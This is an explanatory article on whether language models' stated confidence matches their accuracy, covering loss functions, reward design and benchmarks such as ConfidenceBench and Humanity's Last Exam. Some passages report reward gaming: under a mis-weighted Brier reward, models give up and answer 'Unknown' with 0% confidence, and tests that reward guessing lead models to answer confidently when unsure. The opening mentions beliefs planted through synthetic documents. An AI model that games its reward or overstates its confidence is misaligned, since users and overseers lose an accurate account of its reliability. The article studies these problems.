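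Stated confidence might still reveal the planted claims if it were lower for them than for things the model had learned normally. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this, but they looked for a difference in the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probes they trained to separate true statements from planted falsehoods identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected the odd style of the synthetic documents rather than lower confidence in the claim. A model could therefore have no internal basis for stating lower confidence in a believable falsehood than in a fact.

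Someone who had read the same 40,000 documents might also believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, until they tried it and the cake burned. A model that learns only from text never gets that kind of correction. However, some developers now also train models on tasks where running a program or checking a proof can show that an answer is wrong.

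## Why would training make confidence match accuracy?

Training corrects a language model's predictions at every token, even though a model that learns only from text never observes the events the text describes. The form of the loss function that provides this correction is the main reason to expect the model's confidence to match its accuracy. It also suggests where the match should fail.

### What the loss rewards

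The usual loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1 costs nothing, one with 0.5 costs 0.693, and one with 0.01 costs 4.6. Suppose the training text often contains the words "the director of Fight Club,", and the next word is "David" 70% of the time and "Fincher" the other 30%. If nothing earlier in the text indicates which is coming, the model's average loss depends on the probability it gives to "David":

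predicting 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3567 + 0.3 × 1.2040 = 0.611

predicting 0.9: 0.7 × 0.1054 + 0.3 × 2.3026 = 0.765

Predicting 0.5 is also worse, at 0.693. In general, if the true frequency is p and the prediction is q, the average loss changes at the rate (q − p) / (q(1 − q)) as q increases. It therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, which makes the logarithmic loss a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Other reasonable penalties lack this property. If the loss were the distance between prediction and outcome, and the true frequency were 0.7, predicting 0.7 would give an average loss of 0.42 and predicting 1 would give only 0.30, so training would push the predicted probability of every likely continuation towards 1.

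But p is a frequency in text. If 70% of the pages that quote the line from *Casablanca* give it as "Play it again, Sam", the loss is lowest when the model gives that misquotation a probability of 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that base models can repeat the errors in their training text, and that post-training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions.

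Minimizing the loss can still make a model calibrated about the truth when the text is mostly right and the model is uncertain because it hasn't fully learned it. Suppose the text correctly names the directors of a thousand minor films, but the model has only half learned them and its best guess is right for 70%. If it can't tell which guesses are right, its loss is lowest when it gives each one a probability of 0.7, which matches the share that are true.

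### From tokens to answers

Calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee calibrated answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by a team at Apple, proposes how token prediction could lead to calibrated answers. The team sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer, then checked whether that answer was right.

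Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's responses give the same answer, that favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of the favourite answer less likely, until the answer's total share was 60%. The part of the loss that depends on whether the favourite answer appears would then fall from 0.696 to 0.673. The Apple team proved that a model is perfectly calibrated about its favourite answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind, based only on its level of confidence, would reduce its loss.

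The proof doesn't establish that real models have reached that point. For that, the team assumes that after training on text, no simple correction would improve the model. This is plausible because the model can still fall short of the best possible one. The assumption may fail for some image classifiers, which would explain why they are badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training to reduce the number of errors even after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models closely monitor the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

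The correction also has to be easy for the model to make. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Fincher" less likely overall, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, when the response might still become "It was David Fincher" or "Sofia Coppola, I think". To do that, it must predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The team tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models by giving them a little extra training to output their own distribution of answers directly. Where the models learned to do this well, the answers they gave before the extra training also tended to be well calibrated.

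The team then ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated as long as its responses disagree often enough.

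Post-training often made models' confidence match their accuracy less closely, usually by making them overconfident. The team compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The last was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic loss as text prediction, while preference training doesn't.

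Rewarding right answers can push answer agreement towards 100% even when the model's evidence hasn't changed. Suppose that, given this evidence, "Fincher" has a 0.7 probability of being right and "Coppola" has a 0.3 probability, and that the model earns one point for a right answer. If it answers "Fincher" 70% of the time and "Coppola" 30% of the time, it earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average. If it always answers "Fincher", it earns 0.7 on average, so the reward favours giving that answer every time.

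Reasoning step by step also broke calibration on mathematics problems. The theory predicts this because a model usually can't tell what its final answer will be before it has done the work. The base models became underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong, so the share of attempts that gave that answer was much lower than how often it was right.

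These experiments measure answer agreement, not stated confidence, and the Apple team left open whether stated confidence can become calibrated in a similar way. Text prediction alone may not calibrate it, because a base model that writes "I'm 85% sure" is predicting what a writer would put there. The loss therefore pulls the number towards writers' confidence rather than the model's own accuracy. The theory also applies only if the test questions resemble the training text and right answers are as common in that text as in the test, so the team expects calibration to fail on questions about popular misconceptions.

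### Why calibrated models still make things up

Calibration can require a base model to produce false statements. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern people who appear in no other notice. About 20% of further notices would then concern people who don't appear in the first 1,000, according to an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. A base model that imitates this text should therefore write about unfamiliar people roughly 20% of the time, and any date it gives for them is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

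A model that only repeated birthdays it had read would avoid these errors, but it would give those birthdays more probability than they have in ordinary text, so it would be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated model must make errors at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. Their result assumes that every statement in the training text is true, and it doesn't depend on how the model works.

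Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, minus δ. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.

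The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that the training text repeats many times, such as Einstein's birthday or the director of *Fight Club*, or about sums, which follow rules a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala add that most books and articles also appear in several places, so their result doesn't explain why models invent references. Limited capacity might explain it, since a model has to store far more than titles.

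When a model guesses, its probabilities can still reflect its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the birthday is in autumn. The variation was an appropriate sign of uncertainty, but a user who asked once would have seen only a definite date. The model failed at least partly in how it expressed its uncertainty, which raises the question of why post-training doesn't correct this.

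### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage models to guess by tuning them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

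Their proposal is to include a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table compares the expected scores of an answer that is 85% likely to be right and one that is 60% likely.

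| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 85% | Expected score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.50 | −3.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer whether it is 85% or 60% confident, so the test does not reward it for distinguishing the two. At a threshold of 0.75, it should answer at 85% and abstain at 60%. A tester could learn a lot about a model's confidence from the thresholds at which it stops answering, without asking for a number. Kalai and colleagues call a model that responds correctly to every threshold behaviorally calibrated, and see this as a way to avoid awkward statements such as being 1/365 certain of a birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy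 incentivizes hallucinations*, their later paper in *Nature* (2026), argues against grading by accuracy alone.

A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer, but it doesn't give the model an estimate of how likely its answers are to be right. A model that greatly overestimates its chances would still answer when it should abstain.

### Rewarding the stated number

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checked answers has a similar gap, because the reward depends only on the answer. A model receives the same reward whether it states 60% or 100% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed the paragraphs the model needed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model got 63% of the answers right,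 with an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get the same calibration error and AUROC by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

Damani and colleagues then added a Brier penalty to the reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the model's answer is 85% likely to be right. Stating 85% earns an average reward of 0.72, while stating 60% earns 0.66 and stating 99% earns 0.70. Choosing the answer most likely to be right also earns the most, because an answer with probability p earns an average of p² when the model states p. Damani and colleagues proved that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

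Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this reward and the penalty of t/(1 − t) belong to one family. To get the reward from the penalty, a program can draw a threshold t at random after the model states its confidence q, with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones. The program applies Kalai and colleagues' scoring if q is above t, and treats the answer as "I don't know" if q is below it. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Stating 85% therefore amounts to agreeing to answer at every threshold up to 0.85 and at none above it.

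The training worked well on questions like those it used. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69, while accuracy was 62%, almost the same as after ordinary reinforcement learning. On six other question sets, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead a user. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question with high confidence in each, so its confidence in incompatible answers added up to more than 100%.

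The new reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Damani and colleagues had their model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a number. Without that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its error only to 0.34.

Other kinds of post-training may affect stated confidence differently from answer agreement. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Post-training that damages one measure therefore may not damage the other to the same degree.

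### Where this training fails

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with only this penalty, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every set of questions.

A milder version of the problem appears when the Brier penalty counts for too much. If it counts double, an answer with probability p earns an average of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model then does better to give up and state 0% on any question it would probably get wrong. In one of the team's experiments, this reward lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with training for accuracy alone. Some of the models trained with unsafe rewards answered "Unknown" with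 a confidence of 0. But with the same reward, accuracy collapsed completely on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another, so the incentive doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn.

Even a reward with the right optimum may be hard to learn from. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that the weight changes that most improve accuracy conflict with those that most reduce calibration error. They propose training the two separately, and report that this matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and gave the best calibration of the methods they compared. Their argument is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which is about how the best possible model would behave and doesn't establish whether training will find that model.

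Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identify another obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, and the three models they examined mostly stated a few high numbers at the start. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. They proved that the training's push towards or away from a number is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that states "95%" almost every time therefore gets very little training in when to state "40%".

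They then trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise. The model had mostly changed how often it stated a few common confidence values, which brought its average confidence close to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

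This is less encouraging than the rise in AUROC that Damani and colleagues found. The results may differ because Damani and colleagues started with a base model, while Wang and colleagues started with one that had already learned to reason at length. The questions may also matter, since a missing paragraph in HotpotQA is a visible reason to be less confident, whereas a mistake in a long calculation can be hard to notice.

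To solve this, Wang and colleagues taught the model to state a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning began. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the response was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solved a problem in 60% of its attempts, it learned to state 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one, which still averages 60% over all attempts. They also used equal numbers of examples for each target and didn't train the model to imitate the reasoning in its wrong answers. On 16 tests, this preparation improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

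A small experiment illustrates why the range of examples matters. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. Cacioli originally planned to use only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Almost all the examples therefore had a target near 95%, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When Cacioli added the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.77, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points and it stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. The training made stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but users still couldn't take the numbers literally. This second attempt wasn't part of the original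 plan, so the result needs replication.

Training a model to abstain has had mixed results too. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with error penalties equivalent to those Kalai and colleagues proposed. None of the changes they tested in the reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. They had more success using a separately trained copy of the model to filter its answers. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, this raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, however, the system scored worse than it would have by never answering. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions on a single machine, so a developer with more resources might do better.

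### What checked answers add

Text prediction trains a model to match what people wrote, while reinforcement learning on checked answers can train it on whether its answers pass a test. A program that crashes or a proof that a proof checker rejects has failed, no matter how many people have written that the program works or the theorem is true. Penalizing the model for stating 95% confidence in such an answer bases the correction on that failure.

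Not all checks are this independent. When a model answers a trivia question, the check is usually an answer key that somebody compiled from written sources, so the feedback is still partly testimony. If the key attributes the line "Play it again, Sam" to a character in *Casablanca*, the reward will teach the model to be confident in the misquotation. Automatic marking adds errors too, and Terven and colleagues point out that a program that looks for an exact match can reject a right answer because the key doesn't include that wording. Even so, a carefully compiled key is better evidence than the average page. It is also used to mark the model's own answers, so it can teach the model what it tends to get wrong itself, beyond what text prediction can teach it about the mistakes people tend to make.

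This kind of training also better explains why a model should state 85% rather than 60%. About 85% of its answers were right on the training questions it treated the same way, so stating 60% would have earned a lower reward. This explanation connects the number to the model's successes and failures, which a count of the pages that mention Fincher doesn't do. It holds only if training came close to its goal, and the results of Wang and colleagues are a reason not to assume it did.

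Giving this explanation requires knowing how the training went. The model keeps no record of the questions it got right or of its sources, so it could state a well-calibrated 85% without being able to say where the number came from. A reliabilist wouldn't object, because on that view justification depends on how the confidence came about. Someone who thinks justification requires the believer to have reasons would say that the feedback justifies the developer's trust in the model but not the model's own confidence.

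Leading developers publish little about their training, so a user of a commercial assistant usually can't tell whether training on checked answers influenced its stated 85% confidence at all, or whether the number mostly reflects how people write about being sure.

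## How closely does stated confidence match accuracy in tests?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could judge their own answers with fairly well-calibrated confidence when asked in a suitable way. In 2023, Miao Xiong and colleagues asked models to state how sure they were and found that the stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to do better. Later tests of more models suggest that whether models are overconfident or underconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

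### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues found a nine-point gap between average confidence (88%) and accuracy (79%), but these figures combine sets of questions on which the models did very differently. The team registered its plans before collecting the data, which limited its ability to pick an analysis that suited the results. It tested five models marketed for reasoning (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and six "chat" models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1).

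On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, all the models except the smallest Llama were underconfident. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school admission test, they got 58.6% right and tended to be overconfident. They also tended to be overconfident when they rated answers the experimenters supplied, about half of which were false.

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, though these may contribute in people. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will usually change less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Suppose a model answers two sets of questions of the same size. It gets 95% of the easy set and 55% of the hard set right, while its average confidence falls from 85% to 65%. It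 is ten points underconfident on the easy set and ten points overconfident on the hard one, but its average confidence across both sets equals its accuracy. A figure like nine points therefore depends on how many hard questions the testers included.

The team's data cleaning may also have affected the result. The team kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT puzzles from 230 to 86. If models mostly failed to finish the hardest puzzles, results on the remaining 86 would understate the overconfidence. The team also dropped a small number of responses (54) that hedged with words such as "maybe", which removed some of the cases in which a model showed doubt.

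### Checking confidence against life tables

Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, because logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty. Given a person's sex and an age they have reached, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, but guessing within one year is very hard when the model has almost no information about the person.

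The US Social Security Administration publishes tables of the share of people who die at each age, so the team could calculate the probability that a guess was right. For a guess of age k and a margin of r years, it is:

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that someone who has reached the given age will live to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a person of age i will die before their next birthday. For example, if 60% of men who reach 80 live to 87, and 10% of men aged 87 die before turning 88, then 6% of the men who reach 80 die at 87.

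Unlike most tests, this comparison can judge the confidence stated for a single answer. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right according to the tables, then a stated confidence of 85% was too high, even if the person does die within the range. The comparison assumes that the 2022 death rates in the table will continue to apply, so a model that expected medicine to improve might reasonably have given other numbers.

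With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. The tables determine how hard each question is, so this difference can't come from sorting the questions by how well the models happened to do.

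The two groups of models made almost equally good guesses. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models. Their confidence differed much more:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
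| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The value in the fourth row would be 0 if confidence fully adjusted for difficulty, and about 1 if it didn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with the width of the margin.

Reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The team told all the models to work step by step on this test, and the chat group includes older and smaller models, so size or training could explain part of it. The government's tables may also have been in the models' training data, though that should have helped their accuracy as well as their confidence. LifeEval is good evidence that the hard-easy effect exists in these models, but predicting ages at death from a table is an unusual task, and a model that does it well may still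 be overconfident when answering questions about films or diagnoses.

### Two hundred private questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private, so no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Others require precise arithmetic or the recall of a particular word from a well-known book, for example the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The last 50 are "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

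Each of the 15 models answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% (0.25 × 0.75).

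The comparison with guessing is harsher on the model than it looks, because a guesser who is right one time in four and always states 25% confidence easily gets a fairly good Brier score. A fairer comparison is with a program that has the model's accuracy but always states its overall success rate as its confidence. If that rate is a, the program's Brier score is a × (1 − a), which is the last column of the table.

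| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
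| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, but its confidence was still more useful than a constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was about as useful as a constant. Users of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better on these questions by ignoring its stated confidence and assuming a 55% success rate, though they would need a test to know that rate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave more right answers, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right.

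The human score comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. That score, 0.105, is too close to the leading models' 0.103 to rank the volunteer against them, especially as Gemini's score typically varied by 0.012 between runs. Many more people would need to take the test to establish how well humans do on it.

### Confidence about what nobody could know

On the unknowable questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that models usually stated 25% confidence but were right much more often. The models were therefore underconfident, even though 25% seems like the right confidence for a blind guess among four options.

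The likely reason is that the questions are not completely unknowable. A model can't look up the colour of one kiosk in Madrid, but it may have read enough about Madrid to know which colours are common there. The options might also contain hints, since a person inventing three wrong colours may choose less natural ones. If such clues make the model right 40% of the time, it should state 40% confidence, because 25% would ignore evidence it used to choose its answer. The human tester got 14 of the 50 questions right, or 28%, which is about what blind guessing would produce.

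The prompt may have encouraged models to state 25%, because it defined 25 as "you are guessing randomly among the 4 options", and a model could copy that number when it recognised a question it couldn't answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probabilities may partly reflect instruction-following and the framing of the prompt. The error also has a fairly small effect on the score. If the true success rate is 40%, stating 25% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.15², or about 0.02, while stating 90% would worsen it by 0.25.

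Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions too, although it was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and words from books. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence close to 25% or above 80%. Its confidence apparently reflected whether a question was impossible, but not whether it had made a mistake on a question that looked possible.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The same leading models appear far less well calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists each model's calibration error in percentage points, based on the confidence the model states. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in expected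 calibration error.

If a model stated 100% confidence every time, this error would equal the percentage of its answers that were wrong. The table compares that percentage with the errors that the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists for several models as of 18 February 2026.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
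| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did only slightly better than it would have by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro did better by this standard, but their error was still more than 45 points, so a user could hardly take their stated confidence literally.

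In August 2025, according to an earlier version of the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model got 25.3% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 50. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right, with an error of 39. Much of the drop in error comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is wrong less often has less room to be overconfident. Always stating 100% confidence would have produced an error of 75 with the older model's answers and 45 with the newer one's, so the newer model's error is closer to what it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty.

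Some models are much better calibrated. On the same questions, the second and third most accurate entries in autumn 2026 both got about 46% right, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. Difficult questions therefore don't make this level of overconfidence inevitable.

Mistakes in the exam's answer key probably explain only a little of the measured overconfidence. A model looks overconfident when its correct answer is marked wrong, and FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. But chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the exam, so even if that rate applied to all of those questions, it would affect about 5% of the exam. The benchmark's team has since released a version that it keeps correcting.

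### Why the results disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of ConfidenceBench's categories, but it had a calibration error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the explanation is the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. The model got 76% of the questions right on ConfidenceBench and 34% on Humanity's Last Exam.

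Measured calibration also depends on how the testers chose their questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, an exact-answer question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Such a filter can make even a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 85% confidence and gets 850 right. If the testers keep only the 150 it got wrong, its stated confidence on those questions will still be 85%, but its accuracy will be zero.

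This could account for much of the extreme overconfidence of the models used to filter the questions. When the exam first appeared, every model had a calibration error above 80 and accuracy below 10%. The argument is weaker for later models, because nobody removed the questions they could answer. They may still share many of the older models' mistakes, particularly on questions with a plausible wrong answer. Overconfidence is probably lower on ordinary questions than on the exam, but closer to the exam's level when a user turns to a model only after other models have failed.

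The answer format affects how far a guessing model's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. On a question with four options, a model that is guessing will be right about 25% of the time, so stating 50% makes it 25 points overconfident. If it has to write its own answer, as in 76% of the exam's questions, it will almost never be right by luck, and the same 50% is nearly 50 points too high. In multiple-choice tests, Michael and colleagues also had the models give a probability for every option, which may have drawn attention to the alternatives. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for only one number, for the chosen answer.

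The wording of the request for confidence also matters. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that prompt design substantially affected the calibration of the stated numbers. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, small Qwen models gave ratings that barely agreed from one format to another. Neither of the larger studies repeated its questions with different wordings of the request, so it is unclear how much their results depend on the wording.

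Models also tend to choose round numbers, as people do. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' numbers and 61% of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. Rounding doesn't explain their poor calibration, because rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every time and still had a calibration error of only 0.063. But because of rounding, a stated 85% probably doesn't mean anything different from 83% or 87%.

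More reasoning usually seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting, a modest change compared with the variation between runs. The score with high effort, 0.121, was no better than with the standard setting. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, on which training models to reason could make them worse at declining to answer.

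Step-by-step reasoning also makes it harder to compare stated confidence with token probability. If a model has already written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of the next "C" will be close to 1 whether or not C is right. Michael and colleagues had planned this comparison and still ran it for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. They found similar calibration errors for the two measures, with stated confidence often slightly better.

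Rankings can depend on the measure used. On ConfidenceBench, the human tester had a lower expected calibration error than every model, but two models had slightly better Brier scores than the tester. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but on a smoothed version of calibration error, which avoids sorting answers into bins, Claude scores 0.059 and Gemini 0.115.

### Forecasts of events after training

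When a test uses published questions, the answers may have been in the model's training data. Science trivia is especially likely to have this problem, which may be one reason models do so well on it. Questions about future events avoid the problem because no training text contains the outcome. They are also closer to how people ordinarily use probabilities, which is for questions nobody can answer yet.

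Metaculus, a website where people forecast such events, runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters whom it has chosen for their record. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is:

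score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome 80%, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 79.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03, which corresponds to the bots giving the outcome 65.5% when the professionals gave it 80%. By spring 2026, the average had risen to −1.25.

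Individual bots did worse than the team. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer tournament, and combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, much worse than combining the ten best. The close result therefore reflects the ability of the best systems more than that of AI forecasters in general.

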